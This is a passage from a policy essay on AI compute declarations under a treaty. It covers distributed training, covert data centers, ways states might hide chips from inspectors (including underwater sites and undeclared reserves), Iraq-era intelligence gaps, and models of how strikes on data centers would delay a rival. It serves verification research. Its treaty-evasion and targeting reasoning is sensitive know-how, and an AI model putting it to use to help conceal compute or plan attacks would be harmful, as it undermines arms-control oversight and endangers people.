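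Google's latest version lets sites work at different speeds and keeps going when some of them fail. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a model with 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, across four US regions. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with the chips divided into eight groups matched the quality of conventional training in tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

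Volunteers and small companies, who could join or leave at any time, have trained a larger model over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model, which has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters.

The links between sites may not have to be very good. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that sites could send 5 bits for each number instead of 16 and miss 2 percent of the exchanges with little harm to training. But these figures come from a model with only 22,000 parameters, and Reddy's tests of training language models from scratch stopped long before the models had finished learning. The results are therefore little evidence about the largest models.

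Computing power remains the main obstacle to training leading models over the internet. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about one-thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data center. Internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends held, it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips and large companies could afford more efficient data centers.

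Dividing a run among more sites can also waste computation. In earlier DiLoCo experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, the loss with *n* sites would be:

loss factor = 1.5^(ln *n* ÷ ln 8)

For 1,000 sites, this gives a factor of about 3.8, so 1,000 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would train a model about as well as one campus with 260,000, even though they total one million. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and Google's newer results suggest that the loss with eight groups may now be close to zero. None of these experiments joined hundreds of sites for a frontier-scale run.

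Reinforcement learning suits small sites better, because each can generate attempts at a task without waiting for the others. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in its INTELLECT-2 project to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. But that model had already gone through its initial training elsewhere.

### Would it make small sites worth attacking?

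*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects that train models over the internet from large companies that link several big clusters. The companies are much closer to the frontier, but the sites they link are large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites. The sites would average about 830 megawatts each, roughly the present size of the Abilene campus, and would be easy to find.

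Developers are also still building very large sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., October 2026) credits Meta's gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster with making the company's new Muse models possible. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, November 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link clusters in different regions. These links would let a company train across several large data centers, but they give it no reason to replace a campus with a thousand small sites.

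Spreading a run over more sites also makes each site a less valuable target. If a run uses a single campus, destroying that campus stops it. If it uses eight equal sites and can continue without one of them, losing a site makes the remaining work take about 14 percent longer. With a thousand equal sites, losing ten would add about 1 percent to the remaining time.

Google's simulations suggest that such a run could keep going. Douillard, Rush and colleagues modelled 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. The coordinating program could proceed even if only one group reported. However, the real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the simulated chips came back after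 a failure, which a bombed site would not.

To stop a widely distributed training run, a rival would need to know nearly all of its sites. A complete declaration would therefore be more useful, but only to a rival that could attack hundreds of sites at once. The rival would also need to know which sites were taking part, and in a project like *Covenant-72B*, where participants come and go, a register renewed every 90 days would soon be out of date.

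Small sites could become more important after an attack on the large ones. If a country lost its biggest campuses, its developers might combine their remaining chips, including older ones. Google has already trained a model on two generations of its chips at once without losing quality. A superpower that wanted to suppress its rival's AI development for years would therefore have some use for a list of small sites, although it would need to keep attacking as the rival moved or replaced its chips.

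Distributed training gives inspectors a stronger reason to want these sites on the list. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade a treaty ban on large training runs might divide a run among sites of about 5,000 chips each. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. A threshold of 5,000 H100s would include sites of about 5 to 7 megawatts, below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked.

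Negotiators might reduce the need for such a low threshold by limiting how fast data can enter and leave small clusters. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit that would let a group of 128 chips answer users' questions but not exchange training updates with other groups. Newer training methods make this harder because they need less bandwidth. Douillard reports that in a simulation with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 198. The limit would have to be over 200 times stricter to have the same effect on Decoupled DiLoCo. Inspectors would also have to visit the small sites to check the limit, so they would need the addresses.

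## Do covert sites change the answer?

A covert site is one that its owner hides and leaves out of its compute declaration, so the declaration won't give a rival its address. But a government that joins a treaty may decide to declare a site it has hidden until then, and a rival would probably learn more from that entry than from any other on the list. If the government leaves the site out, the other entries may still help the rival look for it.

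### Declared, withheld or set up later

Suppose a state has secretly installed 50,000 H100-equivalents in a building that foreign analysts take for a factory. If it declares the building when it joins a treaty, its rival learns where the chips are and how many there are. The declaration may also show how the state disguises its sites, and the rival's analysts could then look for other buildings with the same features.

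The state could reveal less by moving the chips to a known campus before it joined, then declaring them there. The rival would learn that the campus held more chips than it had expected, but not where they came from. The MIRI draft would bring nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities anyway.

A declaration contains nothing about a site that the state withholds. A site set up after the state joins can't be in the first declaration either, but its owner needs a source of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips well enough to keep them out of secret sites, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If the owner took chips from a declared site, inspectors could notice the loss at the next count. The most likely source is therefore a stock of chips that the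 state never declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if governments track all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. But they assume the tracking works and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

| Secret site | What the declaration tells a rival directly | What the rival may learn indirectly |
|---|---|---|
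| Declared when the state joins | Address and chips | How the state disguises its sites |
| Withheld when the state joins | Nothing | Which other buildings it can stop investigating, and roughly how many chips are missing |
| Set up after the state joins | Nothing | That chips have disappeared from declared sites, if inspectors recount them |

### A shorter search

A rival looking for a covert site can use the declaration to rule out buildings. Suppose its analysts have a list of 200 buildings that might hold AI chips and can study 40 a year. They need five years to get through the list, and if the covert site is equally likely to be any of the 200, they find it after two and a half years on average. If the declaration accounts for 160 of the buildings, they can study the remaining 40 in one year and find the site after six months on average.

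How much a declaration shortens the rival's search depends on what the 200 buildings are, because it rules out only the suspects it lists. If most of the 200 are cryptocurrency mines or cold stores, they won't be declared, and the rival will still have to tell them apart from the covert site. A high declaration threshold would also limit the benefit, since a list of only the largest campuses would rule out very few suspects. And if the covert site isn't among the 200, the rival won't find it by searching them faster.

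The rival would also have to investigate further before attacking, even with a shorter list of suspects. If the declaration cut the list from 200 buildings to 40, the chance that any particular building is the covert site would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, which is far too low to justify an attack.

Some omissions would stand out more. Suppose analysts are 90 percent sure, judging by a building's cooling and power supply, that it holds enough AI chips to require a declaration. They also think the state would leave one such building in 20 off its list. Before the declaration, they put the chance that this is a covert site, with that many chips but left off the list, at 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent. If the list omits the building, the chance that it holds that many chips falls from 90 to 31 percent, because 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.1) ≈ 0.31. Any such chips would be undeclared, so the chance that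 it is a covert site rises from 4.5 to 31 percent. Inspectors would want to visit this building first, and the rival's spies would take an interest in it too.

### Subtracting declared chips from production

A rival can also compare the number of chips a country declares with an estimate of how many it has. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough calculation of this kind for the whole world, using data from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in these last two groups, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

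The million is a judgement, not a count, and it is small compared with the possible errors. A 5 percent error in the production estimate would amount to about a million chips. The limit could also be too low, because a company could keep some of the chips it is known to own at a secret site. But the untraced chips probably belong to many owners, in which case the largest hidden cluster would be much smaller than a million.

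A national declaration would give a rival a better figure to subtract, but the same problem would remain. Epoch's estimates imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including 660,000 that were smuggled in. Suppose China had then declared 1.7 million. American analysts would see a gap of 300,000, enough for three very large covert sites. But the smuggling figure is itself an estimate, and if the true number were 360,000, there would be no gap.

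Even if 300,000 chips were missing, the Americans would not know where to look. The chips could be in one building, in hundreds of small ones or in a warehouse. Inspectors could use the gap to demand an explanation. Its main value to an attacker would be as a warning of how much computing capacity might survive an attack on the declared sites.

### How hard is it to hide a large site?

Analysts can usually recognise a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They did not test this, and they list concealment among the subjects they investigated too little. Whether such sites can be found also depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, which is secret.

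Large sites will probably become easier to hide as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart note that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. If that continued, a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would need about 32 megawatts instead of 130 after three years, and 12 after five. They also think a state might be able to generate a lot of power in secret, so monitoring the electrical grid might not reveal the site.

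In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could train a frontier model with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice. Companies have already put small data centers underwater, in sealed steel capsules that the sea cools. Microsoft's largest test, off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts. A frontier site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much.

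Power and cooling turned out to be manageable in a sealed underwater capsule, but maintenance is harder because a large training run needs constant repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increased in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or clean an optical connector, but they couldn't reach the hardware inside the capsule, so the owner would need to install many spare parts and connections in advance.

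Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich and determined state could build a covert underwater site, at high cost and with long delays. They think heat-sensing satellites would probably miss a working site, and that it would be hard to distinguish from other electrical equipment using underwater microphones. An observer would have a better chance of detecting it during construction and repairs, which involve specialised shipyards and ships. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need.

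Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a comparatively unlikely choice because a site underground, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, would be much easier to build and maintain. Their point about timing applies on land too. If a state finished its secret site before a treaty began, inspectors would have no construction left to watch. A superpower that had been photographing the country for years could look for the construction in its old images, but a new inspectorate would have to ask for those images.

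People may be more likely than images to reveal a well-hidden site. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements to stronger methods. For finding hidden data centers, those methods include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Nobody knows how well these would work against a state that had chosen its staff for loyalty.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover secret projects. He suggests a treaty could offer them asylum and money, and points to an American programme for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so spies could watch for people who suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing. Inspectors might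 also have the right to search a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none has used it.

A treaty might expose a covert site through whistleblowers even if the state had kept the site off the register. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectorate would have to pass a whistleblower's report on to the United States and China. The state's rival could then receive the address of a site it had never suspected and an insider's description of the work there, which no proposed register would contain.

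Very small projects would stay hidden even with declarations. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. He considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. They are also below the MIRI threshold of 16, so an honest state would not have to declare them. An attacker could hardly justify a strike on a few servers anyway.

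### What the coalition missed in Iraq

Iraq's nuclear program shows how much a powerful adversary can fail to find. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the target list for the American-led air campaign contained only two nuclear-related sites on January 16, 1991, the eve of the attack. UN inspectors later found more than 20 sites involved in the program and described 16 of them as main facilities.

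The comparison makes American intelligence look slightly worse than it was. A target list leaves out places that planners know about but don't consider worth attacking, and planners could add targets after the war started. The inspectors' total also included minor facilities.

In at least one case, the planners knew of the building but not what it was for. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reports that American forces never attacked the Furat nuclear site because they thought it was a general industrial plant. A rival could easily make the same mistake about a converted factory that holds AI chips, even if it had had clear images of the building for years.

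The intelligence on Iraq's other weapons was also incomplete. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* found that American agencies had not identified all the nuclear, biological and chemical facilities and classified their targets differently from one another. The CIA suspected that 34 sites were linked to the chemical weapons program, while UN inspectors looking for chemical weapons visited more than 60. An inspection doesn't prove that a site was involved, so the CIA may have missed fewer sites than these figures suggest.

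Iraq also shows that declarations can leave out a great deal. Before the war, it had declared nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected that material without discovering the secret program. After its defeat, Iraq had to declare its banned weapons to the United Nations. Its first statement, in April 1991, listed nearly 10,000 nerve-gas warheads and some 1,500 chemical bombs and shells. By the end of 1992, Iraq had admitted to about 150,000 chemical munitions.

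Even with access to Iraq, inspectors did not find everything immediately. In September 1991, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* listed equipment that inspectors knew or had heard about but had not yet found. It included parts for calutrons, which enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and machine tools that Iraq had removed from buildings to hide them from inspectors. AI chips are easier to move than most machine tools.

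The one-in-ten figure doesn't apply to a search for AI sites today. There are far more satellites now, and a large AI site uses power day and night. Most advanced chips also come from a few manufacturers, so analysts can start from the total number sold. But China and the United States are much larger than Iraq and have thousands of ordinary data centers where a covert site could go unnoticed. Neither has just lost a war, so neither would have to accept inspectors on the terms imposed on Iraq.

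### Would a complete list make an attack more attractive?

An attacker that doesn't know about every site can't be sure how much an attack will achieve. In 1991 the coalition carried out about 970 strikes on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities, yet most of the nuclear program's sites were not on the original target list and huge stocks of chemical munitions survived. A government planning to cripple a rival's AI industry would have the same worry, and a complete, verified declaration would remove much of it.

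Suppose a rival values a successful attack at 10 if the other country has no hidden reserve of chips and at 2 if there is one. It also expects to lose 8 through retaliation. If the rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that no reserve exists, it expects a benefit of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and holds back. If a declaration and inspections raise that chance to 95 percent, the expected benefit rises to 9.6 and an attack looks worthwhile, even though the rival has learned no new locations.

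The same declaration could also remove the motive for an attack. A government might consider attacking mainly because it fears a secret project, and a verified list would show that there probably isn't one. The benefit of 10 would then shrink. The list would not reassure a rival that wanted the other country to have less computing capacity, because that rival would be worried about the declared campuses.

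How much an attacker with perfect information could achieve is a separate question. A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long strikes would delay the United States or China in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assumes a developer needs a certain amount of effective computation, which grows as companies install more chips and as better algorithms get more out of each chip. The model forecasts when each country would reach that amount, then removes some of its chips and calculates the delay. It uses outside forecasts of chip supply and software progress, and assumes China's share of the world's computing capacity falls to about 9 percent by the time of the attack.

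The most surprising result is that a single attack on data centers has very little effect on the date, even if it destroys 90 percent of a country's computing capacity. This is because most of the chips that matter do not exist yet. A simplified calculation shows why. If an attack destroys a share *d* of the chips, capacity was going to multiply by *g* each year, and the owner still adds all the new chips it had planned, then after *n* years:

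share of planned capacity = 1 − *d* ÷ *g*ⁿ

If *d* is 0.9 and capacity was going to double every year, the country has 10 percent of its planned capacity immediately after the attack, 55 percent after one year, 78 percent after two and 89 percent after three.

Attacks on chip factories cause much longer delays, nearly ten times as long at their peak, but only if they come early. A country close to superintelligence has already installed most of the chips it needs. If the attacker hits both factories and data centers, the delay shrinks more slowly as superintelligence approaches. The attacker does best in the model if it also destroys 90 percent of new chips every month. Even then, no attack in the last year of development causes a delay of more than three years.

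The defender can recover some of that time by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer. Suppose that developer had 20 percent of the country's computing capacity before the attack. In the model, serving customers takes 37 percent of a leading developer's capacity at first, which would leave 12.6 percent of the national total for research. If the attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's chips, the government could give the developer nine-tenths of the remainder, or 9 percent of the original total. If the developer used all of it for research, it would still have 71 percent of its earlier research capacity.

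These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that a country under attack sticks to its construction plans. Private investors might refuse to pay for more data centers, and the government would then have to fund them instead. The model also assumes that progress in algorithms continues to speed up. If either assumption is wrong, attacks could cause longer delays. A government that believed its rival was months from a decisive advantage might also highly value even a short delay.

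A serious attempt would involve several dozen targets, including both data centers and chip factories. China would have to hit more than the United States would, because American computing capacity is much larger. Most of the important data centers would be large campuses that both governments probably already know about, and a compute declaration would not cover chip factories. The model estimates delay from the share of capacity destroyed, regardless of how the attacker found the sites. Its estimates therefore already assume that the attacker knows enough to destroy that share, and better information could add at most the difference between destroying, say, 80 percent and 90 percent.

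A declaration would also help an attacker much less with the repeated attacks that work best in the model. After the first attack, the victim would surely stop updating its register, and the attacker would have to find each new data center on its own.

### Why fear of attack could keep sites off the list

If a small reserve of chips could keep the leading developer running after an attack, a government has a strong reason to hide one. It might want the chips only as insurance, with no plan to break the treaty's limits on training. But its rival could not tell the reserve from a secret training project, because both would be undeclared chips at an undeclared site.

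A government deciding whether to withhold a site would have to weigh its safety against the risk of being caught. If secrecy lowers the chance of losing the site in an attack by *q*, the site is worth *L*, the chance of discovery is *p* and discovery would cost the government *C*, then withholding pays if:

*q* × *L* > *p* × *C*

Suppose keeping a site secret lowers the chance of losing it by 5 percentage points but carries a 30 percent chance of being caught. Withholding the site is then worthwhile only if the harm from being caught would be less than a sixth of the site's value. If the chance of being caught is 1 percent, withholding is worthwhile as long as that harm would be less than five times the site's value.

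For a famous campus, *q* is close to zero because the rival already knows where it is. The government gains nothing by leaving it out and would certainly be caught. The government has the strongest reason to withhold sites that the rival doesn't know about and would struggle to find, which are also the sites whose declaration would add most to the rival's knowledge. A real declaration would therefore probably contain less new information than a completely honest one.

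Treaty designers could set harsher penalties for cheating. The penalty under the MIRI draft could be severe, since members may destroy AI hardware if there is credible evidence of a violation. This might persuade governments to declare almost everything, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous. If American analysts overestimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China, an honest Chinese declaration would look incomplete, and Beijing would struggle to prove that the missing chips had never existed.

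A gentler approach would be an amnesty, in which governments agreed not to punish anyone for secret sites or smuggled chips declared within the first few months. This would encourage honesty without raising the penalty for mistakes. A government that expected war might still prefer to keep its reserve of chips hidden for fear of attack. If it could move the chips to a known campus before declaring them, it would at least not have to reveal where they had been hidden.
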